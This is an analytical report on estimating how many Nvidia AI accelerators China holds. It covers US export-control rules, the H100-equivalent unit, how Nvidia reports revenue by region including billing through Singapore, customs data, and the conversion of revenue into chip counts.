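# Estimating how many Nvidia AI chips China holds, bought legally or smuggled

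## What counts as a Chinese holding of Nvidia chips

A Chinese holding of Nvidia chips means the AI accelerators physically in mainland China or Hong Kong, whoever owns them. An AI accelerator is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia, the American company that sells the most of them, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), a name left over from video games. No public body counts how many are in China. Nvidia does not consistently disclose how many units of each model it sells, so researchers estimate sales from its revenue and prices, as in Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*.

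The number of chips matters because developers can combine their computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire measures a country's output of AI hardware by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips. He estimates that the computing power used in a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by networking more of them. After training, the stock of chips also limits how many users a company can serve and how much computation it can use for each answer.

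The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit China's stock of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department rule that began these controls, lists weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance among its reasons. A small Chinese stock would be some evidence that the controls work, and a large smuggled share would be some evidence that they are being evaded. Neither would prove much without an estimate of what Chinese firms would have bought if there were no controls. There was certainly demand, as McGuire notes that Nvidia drew 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China before the controls.

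### How the rules sorted the stock into layers

Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, and for a little over two years Chinese customers could buy it freely. These chips are the oldest of China's legal holdings and the worst documented. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so researchers have to infer the Chinese share. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a less precise range for the A100 than for any other legal Nvidia chip. The estimate may also miss early sales, because ChinaTalk takes its figures from Epoch AI, whose Nvidia series starts only in 2022, about eighteen months after the launch.

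The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. The A100 and its successor, the H100, reached both limits, so they needed a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.

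The controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. For China it made the A800 and H800, which limited the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and it left their computing speed roughly unchanged. These two chips form the second layer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October and effective on 17 November 2023. The rule replaced the old pair of tests with new ones that used the processing score alone or combined it with performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip. Some chips with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if they were dense enough. The Bureau's reason, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that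 chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

Neither of the new measures accounted for memory. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than an H100 but has fast memory. It began shipping the chip in February 2024 and sold it in China until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence. The US government approved sales again that summer, but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

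The last category is the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a processing score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. By late February Nvidia had still sold none, a US official told Congress, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By November the company had stopped shipping again, after one quarter with $2.4 billion of licensed sales, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

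These rules govern exports, so a new one does not affect chips already in the country. An A800 that reached Shanghai in the summer of 2023 still counts as a legal purchase, but an identical one that a trader carried in without a licence in 2024 counts as smuggled. So you often need to know when a chip in a Chinese data centre entered the country, as well as its model, to tell whether it was smuggled. A Blackwell chip such as the B200, from the generation after the H100 and H200, is easier to classify because the US government has never cleared it for sale to China.

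### One unit for unequal chips

Adding up an A800 and a B200 as "two chips" would hide most of the difference between them. Researchers therefore convert to H100-equivalents, written H100e. Epoch AI defines the unit by peak 8-bit operations, meaning calculations on numbers stored in eight bits:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's)

The peak is the "dense" figure, which leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, for instance, 29,250 A800s equal 9,222 H100e, or 0.315 H100e each.

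| Chip | First shipped | Position for buyers in China | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | No licence needed until October 2022 | about 0.32 |
| A800 | October 2022 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rules | about 0.32 |
| H800 | Late 2022 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rules | 1 |
| H20 | February 2024 | No licence needed until April 2025 | about 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | Late 2022 and 2024 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 | 1 |
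| B200 | Late 2024 | Licence needed; presumption of refusal | about 2.5 |

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is based on a chip's specified peak operations, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It is most misleading for the H20. Peak operations are a fair guide to a chip's usefulness for training, which usually keeps the arithmetic units busy. When a chip runs a trained model, however, it must read the model's stored parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, and the arithmetic units are often idle in the meantime. Speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, and Nvidia left the H20 plenty of it. A thousand H20s count as 150 H100e, but ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users. By that measure, the same thousand chips would equal a thousand H100s or more.

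This correction is large for China. In ChinaTalk's figures, H20s outnumber all other legally sold Nvidia chips by more than three to one but supply only about half of the H100e total. That total is suitable for judging whether a Chinese laboratory could train a very large model, but it is too low for estimating how many people Chinese companies can serve.

The H200 has the same problem in a milder form. It has the same processor die as the H100, so it gets the same score despite its better memory. Using 8-bit figures is a problem for Blackwell chips because they can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 cannot. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a B300, the later Blackwell model, performs three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8. The same analysis found little sign in late 2025 that leading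 developers used 4-bit arithmetic for training, which supports using 8-bit figures for that period. If the practice spreads, a factor of 2.5 will undervalue smuggled Blackwells.

### Bought, present, working, rented

Published figures for "China's chips" mix up four quantities: chips that Chinese firms have bought, chips physically in China, working chips in China, and chips abroad that Chinese firms rent time on.

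Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 1,000 H200s through a subsidiary. It sends 600 to a data centre in Guangdong and 400 to one in Malaysia, where the subsidiary owns them and rents them to the parent company. Two years later, 30 of the chips in Guangdong have failed. A tally of Chinese purchases would be 1,000. The holding is the 600 chips in Guangdong, of which 570 still work, and the other 400 count as chips rented abroad. An analyst who added the purchases in company accounts to the rented chips in a report on Malaysian data centres would get 1,400, because the 400 chips in Malaysia would be counted twice.

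James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved buyer had a US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, and that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. Multiplying the allowance by the number of buyers would therefore overstate the holding several times over, even if every chip were delivered.

It is unclear how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies own abroad, but the holding excludes them. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that US controls let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services but not own and operate them, and he saw no evidence of a large Chinese-owned AI cluster outside China. Five months later, the Commerce Department issued guidance to close a possible loophole for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese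 Firms* (2026) reported that subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have been receiving the best American chips for almost a year.

Whether rented chips count makes the largest difference to the totals. ChinaTalk's headline figure is 2.8 million H100e for all the computing power China can use. Over a million of that is remote access, the least certain component, and about 900,000 is Chinese-made chips. Nvidia chips inside China, legal and smuggled together, come to roughly 900,000 H100e, about a third of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only chips and servers physically moved into China, so it excludes cloud use abroad, which the controls then in force generally permitted. Comparing the two estimates requires subtracting the remote share from ChinaTalk's figure.

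The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that 15 percent of the computing performance in its dataset is in China and about 75 percent is in the United States. It also notes that many of the systems are open to remote customers, so these shares do not show who is using them.

Almost every estimate ignores broken chips. Epoch AI's database counts chips as delivered, whether or not a data centre has switched them on, and makes no explicit deduction for retirements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a typical lifespan at three to six years. The reason given for leaving retirements out is that worldwide sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly matter. This reasoning is weaker for China, where controls interrupted the growth. By December 2026, even the newest A100s sold there without restriction are four years old. But A100s make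 up only about 7 percent of the Nvidia computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate for China, so losing all of them would not change the total much. Failures among smuggled chips could matter more, since Nvidia would not service them, but nobody has published a failure rate.

### Reading a range

Because many of the inputs are guesses, most estimates are given as a median with a 90% interval, the range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Estimators usually produce these with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

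If investigators believe a smuggling ring made 10 to 30 shipments of 50 to 200 chips each, and know nothing more, the total could be anywhere from 500 to 6,000 chips. Either extreme is unlikely, because both numbers would have to be at the same end of their ranges. To estimate how likely different totals are, a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range, such as 17 shipments and 120 chips, and multiplies them to get a total, in this case 2,040. ChinaTalk's simulation of smuggling in 2025 did this 200,000 times. The median is the middle result when all the results are sorted by size, and the 90% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest and highest 5 percent.

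Such intervals tend to be lopsided, because a product of several uncertain numbers can go far above its median but never below zero. For example, Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The 90 percent also depends on the input ranges, which people choose. When news broke of a US case against Supermicro executives over $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its simulation. This raised the median for 2025 by 30 percent, with no change in the actual number of chips.

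ChinaTalk calculated its range for all smuggled chips by adding the low ends of its 2024 and 2025 ranges, then adding the high ends. This is correct only if the errors in the two years' estimates are fully correlated, for instance because the same misjudgement about how much smuggling stays hidden affects both. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the true 90% interval is narrower than the published one.

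## Nvidia's revenue by region and billing through Singapore

Nvidia's accounts are the best-documented evidence about its sales to China. The company files an annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These include a table of revenue by region, with one line for China and Hong Kong together. Dividing that figure by the price of a chip doesn't show how many chips China bought, because the table has never measured where chips end up. Nvidia also changed what the table measures in late 2025.

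### Two ways to sort the same sales

Through the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, the place to which it addressed the invoice. The table listed the United States, Singapore, Taiwan, China and "other". From the next quarter on, Nvidia reported revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer had its own line. Nvidia (2026) said in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that headquarters give "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also recalculated fiscal 2024 and 2025 by headquarters, so revenue for those two years is available on both bases.

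A Chinese internet company might buy AI servers for a data centre in Malaysia through its Singapore subsidiary. If the subsidiary buys directly from Nvidia, the sale counts as Singaporean by billing location and Chinese by headquarters, though the chips go to Malaysia. If it instead orders from a Taiwanese server maker, which buys the chips from Nvidia and is billed in Taiwan, the sale counts as Taiwanese by both measures, even though a Chinese company paid for the servers and will use them.

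Much of Nvidia's revenue comes through intermediaries. Nvidia calls any firm that buys from it a direct customer, including server makers, distributors, system integrators and large cloud companies. In its report on the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said that its regional table assigns revenue by where direct customers are headquartered, and warned that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

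| Period | China by billing location | China by headquarters | China's share of all revenue, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $10.3 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | no full-year figure | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | none | $4.55 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | none | $7.88 billion | 8% |

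The choice between billing location and customer headquarters affects China's measured growth as well as its revenue in any one year. By billing location, Nvidia's revenue from China grew by about two thirds between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while its total revenue more than doubled, so China seemed to be falling behind. By headquarters, revenue from Chinese customers doubled, almost keeping pace with the total. For fiscal 2025, switching from billing location to headquarters raises China's revenue by 46 percent, even though the number of chips is the same.

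The annual figure for fiscal 2026 masks a sharp fall during the year. On the headquarters basis, China accounted for $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $4.0 billion in the next, after the United States began to require a licence for the H20. Subtracting those two quarters from the annual total leaves $6.0 billion for the second half of the year. The figure for the quarter to April 2026 was $4.55 billion, less than half that of a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The rebound to $7.88 billion in the following quarter is harder to explain, and it shows that the revenue Nvidia attributes to China now has little to do with AI chips arriving there.

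### What else the China line contains

The table covers everything Nvidia sells: AI accelerators, graphics cards for gamers, chips for workstations and cars, and data-centre networking equipment. Nvidia reports revenue by product and by region, but it does not break down each region's revenue by product, so researchers have to estimate how much of China's total came from accelerators.

The simplest assumption is that Chinese customers buy the same mix of Nvidia products as everyone else. In fiscal 2025, data-centre computing products brought in 78 percent of Nvidia's revenue, networking 10 percent and gaming 9 percent. Applying the 78 percent to China gives $13.4 billion of computing products by billing location and $19.6 billion by headquarters. The choice of regional basis therefore changes the estimate by more than $6 billion, apart from any uncertainty about the price of an H20.

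The assumption is weak. Chinese customers could not legally buy Nvidia's most expensive accelerators, which would lower computing's share of revenue from China. The global mix also changes quickly. In fiscal 2024, gaming was 17 percent of revenue and computing products only 64 percent. A fixed percentage for China would be wrong in at least one of the two years, and probably both.

Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026 lists $7.88 billion of revenue for China, of which at least $7.0 billion came from something other than licensed H200s. Nvidia had US licences to ship H200s to particular Chinese customers, but the Chinese government restricted the sales. The H200s it did ship under those licences brought in less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion.

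Gaming products cannot plausibly account for the remaining $7.0 billion. Nvidia now groups its gaming, workstation, robotics and car products as "Edge Computing", and customers with headquarters in China would have had to provide 97 percent of that category's $7.2 billion in worldwide revenue that quarter. Some of the $7.0 billion almost certainly came from data-centre products other than licensed H200s, such as networking equipment or accelerators for use outside China. The filing does not break the amount down by product.

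Purchases for use abroad are the more serious problem in estimating China's holding. They add to China's revenue on the headquarters basis but not to the stock of chips in China. NTD reported a possible loophole for foreign subsidiaries, which suggests that these purchases were not trivial. The headquarters figure therefore overstates what Nvidia's openly Chinese customers brought into China, by an amount that cannot be determined from the accounts.

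Revenue by billing location can understate or overstate what reached China. It leaves out chips that a Chinese company bought through a foreign subsidiary and then shipped legally to the mainland. It also includes sales to foreign firms with an office or factory in China or Hong Kong, even if those firms sent the finished products abroad. The $17.1 billion and $25.0 billion figures for fiscal 2025 are both invoice totals, so the amount that entered the country could be below the first or above the second.

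### Singapore becomes the second-largest market

Singapore drew more attention than China in the old table. Invoices addressed there came to about $6.8 billion in fiscal 2024, or 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, or 18 percent. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, reported that the figure reached $10.2 billion, or 22 percent, in the quarter to July 2025, up 81 percent from a year earlier. Singapore, with about six million people, had become Nvidia's second-largest market, behind the United States.

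The rise came just after Washington barred sales of the A800 and H800 to China in October 2023. Chinese buyers could no longer order good accelerators openly, and Singapore, a trading hub with close business ties to China, was suddenly ordering several times as many. Many people therefore suspected that Chinese buyers were ordering through Singapore. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, cited the Singapore figure as supporting evidence in a June 2025 paper on chip smuggling.

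Nvidia billed $23.7 billion through Singapore in fiscal 2025, enough to buy about 950,000 accelerators at an illustrative $25,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. If all of Singapore's billing had been for smuggled H100s, that one year would have exceeded the median for the entire period by over 40 percent. This calculation overstates the number of chips, because some of the money went on networking and other products, but it shows that most of the billing needs an explanation other than smuggling.

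### What Nvidia and Singapore replied

Nvidia attributed Singapore's large share of billing to customers who centralize their invoicing there. Its annual report for fiscal 2025, quoted in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), stated that products billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of total revenue. Singapore's share by billing was nine times as large.

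The question became urgent for Singapore in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model strong enough to raise doubts about the export controls. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) relayed Nvidia's explanation that major American and European companies buy through their Singapore entities for use in the United States and other Western countries, and its statement that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The government itself put physical deliveries to Singapore at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

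Both percentages are credible and consistent with each other. Low deliveries to Singapore rule out a large flow of chips through Singapore's own warehouses, but they do not show where the other chips went. If Nvidia's customer bought a server through a Singapore office and sent it straight to Malaysia, it would not count as a delivery to Singapore, even if someone later flew it to Shenzhen.

Even 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue is a large amount by the standards of smuggling. In fiscal 2025 it was $1.3 billion, enough to buy about 52,000 accelerators at the same illustrative price of $25,000 each. Singapore's own data centres would absorb many of these, and nobody has shown that most of them went missing. But prosecutors there have brought a fraud case over servers containing Nvidia chips, so at least some of the shipments to Singapore are suspect.

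Nvidia stated in its August 2025 filing, which covered the quarter to July, that US-based customers accounted for more than 99 percent of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed in Singapore. Controlled products are those under US export restrictions, which are the ones worth smuggling. If Nvidia's figure is right, customers based outside the United States placed at most about $100 million of such orders through Singapore that quarter, enough to buy around 4,000 accelerators.

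This is the strongest of the official replies because it concerns the relevant products and buyers. But it covers only one quarter, at the end of the period of suspected smuggling through Southeast Asia. It also identifies only the customers that ordered the chips, and an American customer can be a server maker that sells to someone else.

### What the change of basis reveals

Nvidia recalculated its old figures by customers' headquarters, so outsiders can check the explanation against data that the company did not publish for that purpose. The recalculation should move revenue from Singapore to the United States if American companies were using Singapore for their invoices, and to China if Chinese companies were.

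| Region, fiscal 2025 | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion | +$16.2 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | no separate line | −$23.7 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| China and Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | +$7.9 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion | −$3.5 billion |

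Each change in the table is a net shift, the sales that moved into a region minus those that moved out. The table therefore doesn't establish that about two thirds of Singapore's revenue was American and one third Chinese, though it may look that way at first.

Suppose Nvidia bills an American cloud company $10 million in Singapore, a Chinese company $2 million in Singapore, and a Taiwanese server maker $3 million at its office in California. Sorting these sales by the customer's headquarters instead of by billing location adds $10 million to the US total and removes $3 million, a net gain of $7 million. Taiwan gains $3 million, China gains $2 million, and Singapore loses $12 million. The Taiwanese company was billed in California, but someone who saw only the net changes might conclude that Taiwanese companies had been buying through Singapore.

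Companies headquartered in China spent $25.0 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2025. Nvidia sent only $17.1 billion of invoices to addresses in China, and some of that may have been billed to non-Chinese companies. Chinese companies must therefore have had at least $7.9 billion of their purchases, nearly a third of the total, invoiced elsewhere. This minimum follows from Nvidia's accounts without any assumption about Singapore.

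It is unclear how much of that went through Singapore. In principle, almost all of it could have been in the old "other" line, which also happened to total $7.9 billion. A simple guess is that Singapore and "other" lost revenue to the remaining regions in the same proportions. China received 29 percent of the combined gains, which would put Chinese purchases through Singapore at about $6.9 billion. This figure is only illustrative, but it is probably closer to the truth than zero or $23.7 billion.

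The table also puts an upper limit on how much Singapore's own companies can have bought. After the change, Nvidia counted their purchases under "other", along with those of customers from every country except the United States, Taiwan and China. "Other" totalled $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, so at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed through Singapore came from companies with headquarters in those three places. This fits Nvidia's description of Singapore as an invoicing centre for foreign firms.

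The same limit applies to smuggling through front companies. If traders set one up in Singapore, Malaysia or the Gulf and ordered accelerators directly from Nvidia, Nvidia would record the sale under "other" unless it knew of a parent company in China. All such fronts together could have bought at most $4.4 billion of products in fiscal 2025, and that total also includes sales to every legitimate direct customer in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the rest of the world. A larger flow would have had to pass through companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China.

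The evidence for Nvidia's explanation is stronger for the quarter to July 2025. The United States accounted for around $23.5 billion of revenue by billing location, according to *Nvidia’s Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026), a Straits Times explainer. By customer headquarters, it accounted for $32.9 billion. The $9.4 billion difference is close to the $10.2 billion that Nvidia billed in Singapore. Net shifts can mislead here too, but this result would be expected if nearly all the revenue billed in Singapore came from American companies, as the 99 percent figure implies.

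The match is much weaker for fiscal 2025 as a whole, when the American gain was only about two thirds of Singapore's total. One possible reason is that Chinese companies could buy the H20 without a licence throughout that year, and some may have had the invoices sent to their Singapore offices. By the quarter to July 2025, the US government required a licence and those orders had mostly stopped. If so, much of the Chinese money that passed through Singapore in fiscal 2025 paid for legal chips, or for chips that the buyers used abroad. Nvidia has published nothing that would confirm this explanation.

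### Diverted servers in the American line

Sorting revenue by customers' headquarters shows purchases by Chinese companies that buy under their own names. It is much less useful for detecting smuggling, because smugglers need a seller that Nvidia trusts.

Suppose an American server maker buys 2,000 accelerators from Nvidia, installs them in 250 servers and sells the servers to a company in Southeast Asia. That company declares that it will run them in its own data centre, but repacks them and ships them to China. Nvidia would count its sale as US revenue because its direct customer has its headquarters in the US. The regional table would not show the later shipment to China, and Nvidia would have no reason to correct the table even if investigators proved the diversion.

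This route is a realistic possibility. Executives of Supermicro, a Californian company, face a US case over servers with Nvidia chips. When revenue is classified by customer headquarters, Nvidia's sales to Supermicro count as American, wherever the servers went. A finding that "US-based customers" placed 99 percent of the orders billed in Singapore is therefore good evidence of who bought the chips from Nvidia, but much weaker evidence of who has them now.

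Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under US investigation over suspected diversion to China. In the Senate Finance Committee letter, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren put its purchases of Nvidia chips at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. If Megaspeed had bought all of them directly from Nvidia as a customer headquartered in Singapore, Nvidia would have counted the sales under "other". But that line totalled only $6.4 billion over a slightly longer period, fiscal 2025 and the first half of fiscal 2026. Either Megaspeed bought much of its equipment through server makers, or Nvidia assigns Megaspeed's headquarters to another region, or the $12 billion includes more than Nvidia's own revenue. In any of these cases, nobody could have found the best-known suspected diversion from the regional table.

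Revenue from Taiwan presents the same problem on a larger scale, because Taiwanese manufacturers build servers for customers worldwide. Nvidia rarely discloses where its final customers are, but for fiscal 2026 it estimated that 76 percent of data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Total revenue from Taiwan was $42.3 billion, so the other 24 percent was at most $10.2 billion, and it included sales to ordinary customers in Taiwan, Japan and the Gulf.

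The estimate narrows the range of sales that could hide Chinese demand. But it relies on what buyers told their suppliers, and a smuggler's claim about the end customer shouldn't be trusted. Nvidia has also stopped publishing the estimate, according to *Выручка NVIDIA от тайваньских клиентов достигла $30 млрд за квартал*, a report on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. The timing is unfortunate because revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the quarter to April 2026 to $27.0 billion in the next, and the site put it at about $30 billion in the quarter to October.

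The Financial Times found that Nvidia's Singapore business had $104 billion of external revenue in 2025, up 72 percent, as relayed in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). That would be nearly half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. The figure appears to count everything Nvidia's Singapore operation sold, wherever its customers were. It cannot continue the older series, which counted invoices to customers in Singapore, because growth of 72 percent implies about $60 billion the year before, when those invoices came to $23.7 billion. The new figure is relevant to where Nvidia pays tax, but it is not evidence that more than four times as many chips passed through Singapore.

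### What customs statistics can add

Customs statistics track goods crossing borders, which neither version of Nvidia's table does. Taiwan publishes its exports by product and destination, and Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore publish imports. If server shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia jump, more equipment left for Malaysia, regardless of who was billed. Customs data can therefore be used to check the claim that products billed in Singapore went elsewhere.

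Customs totals are hard to convert into a number of chips. An Nvidia server can share a customs code with servers that contain no accelerators, and the data give a value or a weight for the whole category, with no model numbers. A researcher has to guess how much of the category was AI hardware, how much of that was Nvidia's, and the price per chip.

An increase in imports is also poor evidence of smuggling by itself. Malaysia has been building data centres rapidly, many of them for American and Chinese cloud companies, and these need servers. The relevant quantity is imports minus recorded re-exports and the servers installed in local data centres. Suppose a country reports $10 billion of AI server imports and $2 billion of re-exports, and its data centres hold $7 billion of the servers. That leaves $1 billion unexplained. But if ordinary servers make up 10 percent of the import figure,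 nothing is missing.

Customs records for the final leg to China do not help, because smugglers either declare the goods as something else or do not declare them. Aggregate customs data can set an upper limit on the hardware available for diversion in a country, and investigators can use them to decide which countries to examine. Researchers cannot yet use them to estimate how many chips reached China. For that, they need records of individual shipments, or Nvidia's own figures by product and destination.

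At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott requested a "complete accounting" of Nvidia's Southeast Asian business, including Singapore and Malaysia, in both revenue and chips, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who had stepped down as chief executive in November, agreed that the company would provide it. A list of chips by country would be far more informative than the regional table, though it would still show only the first declared destination.

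### Why Nvidia changed the table, and what the SEC is examining

The timing of the change has also raised suspicions. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. Its report for the quarter to July still had a line for Singapore, but its next report did not. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that public information cannot show whether concerns about Megaspeed caused the change.

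Huang said at the hearing that classifying revenue by customer headquarters helped shareholders understand "where our chips were being shipped to". John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, objected that a customer's headquarters cannot show where a chip ended up, as reported in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Stark is right, and Nvidia itself warns in its filings that the shipping location may differ from the headquarters. Stark also noted that the accounting rules allow companies to classify revenue by headquarters. The change can therefore be lawful, and an improvement for some purposes, even though Huang described it incorrectly.

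In mid-November 2026, newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia. The investigation would matter for estimates of China's holding if the agency suspected Nvidia of recording sales in the wrong region, but nothing published by early December establishes that it does. The Wall Street Journal reported that the inquiry covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, but could not determine its full scope (IANS, *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures*, 2026). Reuters learned that enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues, but not which ones (Ma, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, 2026).

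The regional revenue table is an obvious candidate for the subject of the accounting inquiry, because Nvidia changed this disclosure to investors at a suspicious moment. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, drawing on American reports, described any connection between the inquiry and the change as unclear. Huang told the Senate that he knew of discussions with the SEC but not the details. The SEC does not comment on whether investigations exist, and many end without action.

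Nvidia then missed the 4 December deadline for its report on the quarter to October 2026. It blamed a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might go unnoticed. Nvidia attributed the weakness to senior managers, who failed to set a proper tone and to report relationships as company policy requires, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). It also told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessments of those controls and on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). This is a reason for some caution about the accounts in general, though it isn't evidence that any of the regional figures are wrong.

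The latest quarterly report with a regional table that Nvidia has filed so far covers the quarter to July 2026. For the quarter to October, Nvidia disclosed $2.4 billion for shipments to China of Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200. This figure is more useful for counting chips than a total for China would be, because both the product type and the destination are known.

A letter from Senators Wyden and Warren requests a list of Nvidia's customers in Singapore with the revenue from each, and a breakdown by product and final export destination of the chips billed there in fiscal 2025. With this data, researchers could replace the net shifts with actual flows and see how much of the $7.9 billion of Chinese purchases invoiced abroad passed through Singapore. The senators set a deadline of 14 December 2026 for a reply.

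## Counting the A800, H800 and H20 chips sold legally

Nvidia's regional table doesn't separate accelerators from the company's other products, so Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from data-centre "compute", which consists mostly of AI accelerators and the servers that hold them. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s, nearly all to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk used these counts in its April 2026 estimate and added 198,000 A100s, a much less certain number.

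### From a quarter's revenue to a number of chips

The quarter to April 2025 is the simplest example because Nvidia disclosed its H20 revenue, which was $4.6 billion, or about 13 percent of its compute revenue. Epoch AI assumes that an H20 cost between $10,000 and $13,000 that year. Its central price is the geometric mean (the square root of the two prices multiplied together), which is about $11,400.

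$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

At $10,000 each, the same revenue would buy 460,000 chips, and at $13,000 it would buy 354,000.

Nvidia doesn't report revenue by chip model for most quarters, so Epoch AI estimates each model's percentage share from what executives tell investors. Executives said, for example, that H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue by January 2023, and that Blackwell chips supplied nearly 70 percent of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI also subtracts 1 to 5 percent of compute revenue for software and cloud services. It leaves out networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately.

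Epoch AI uses ranges instead of single values for uncertain inputs, and publishes a median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile for each chip and quarter. It converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end in late January, April, July and October, into calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate. This method places some of the H20 sales of early 2025 in late April, after the United States had begun to require a licence. The effect on the totals is small, but the quarterly figures are too imprecise to date a shipment to within a few weeks.

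In late 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent too high for the H100s and H200s and 15 percent too low for the Blackwells. That is a good result for a calculation based on analysts' remarks and press reports of prices. It supports the general approach, but because Huang's figures leave out China, they do not test the share of revenue that Epoch AI assigns to chips sold to China.

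### Chip prices and server prices

Customers usually buy accelerators in servers of eight, and press reports often give the price of the whole server. In one breakdown of an eight-chip H100 server, the server sold for about 38 percent more than its chips. At that markup, if Nvidia sold only the chips, dividing its revenue by one-eighth of the server's price would undercount them by more than a quarter.

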